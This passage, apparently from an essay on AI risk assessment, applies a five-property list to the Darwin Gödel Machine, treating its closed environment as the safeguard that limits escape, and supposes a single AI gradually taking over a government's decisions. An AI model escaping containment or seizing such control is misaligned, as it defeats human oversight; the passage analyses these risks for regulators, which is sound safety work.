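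The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties on the list, but it runs in a closed environment, which restricts the fifth. Boudry could accept that it contains an evolutionary process, and Müller and colleagues could accept that it has little opportunity to spread. They would still disagree about how soon a similar system might escape, but they could use the list to identify the closed environment as the safeguard to watch.

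An assessment of this kind would miss some ways humans could lose control. A single AI that gradually took over a government's decisions without ever copying itself or changing would easily pass. Rana and Singh accept that regulators must also keep testing for capability, deception and human oversight.
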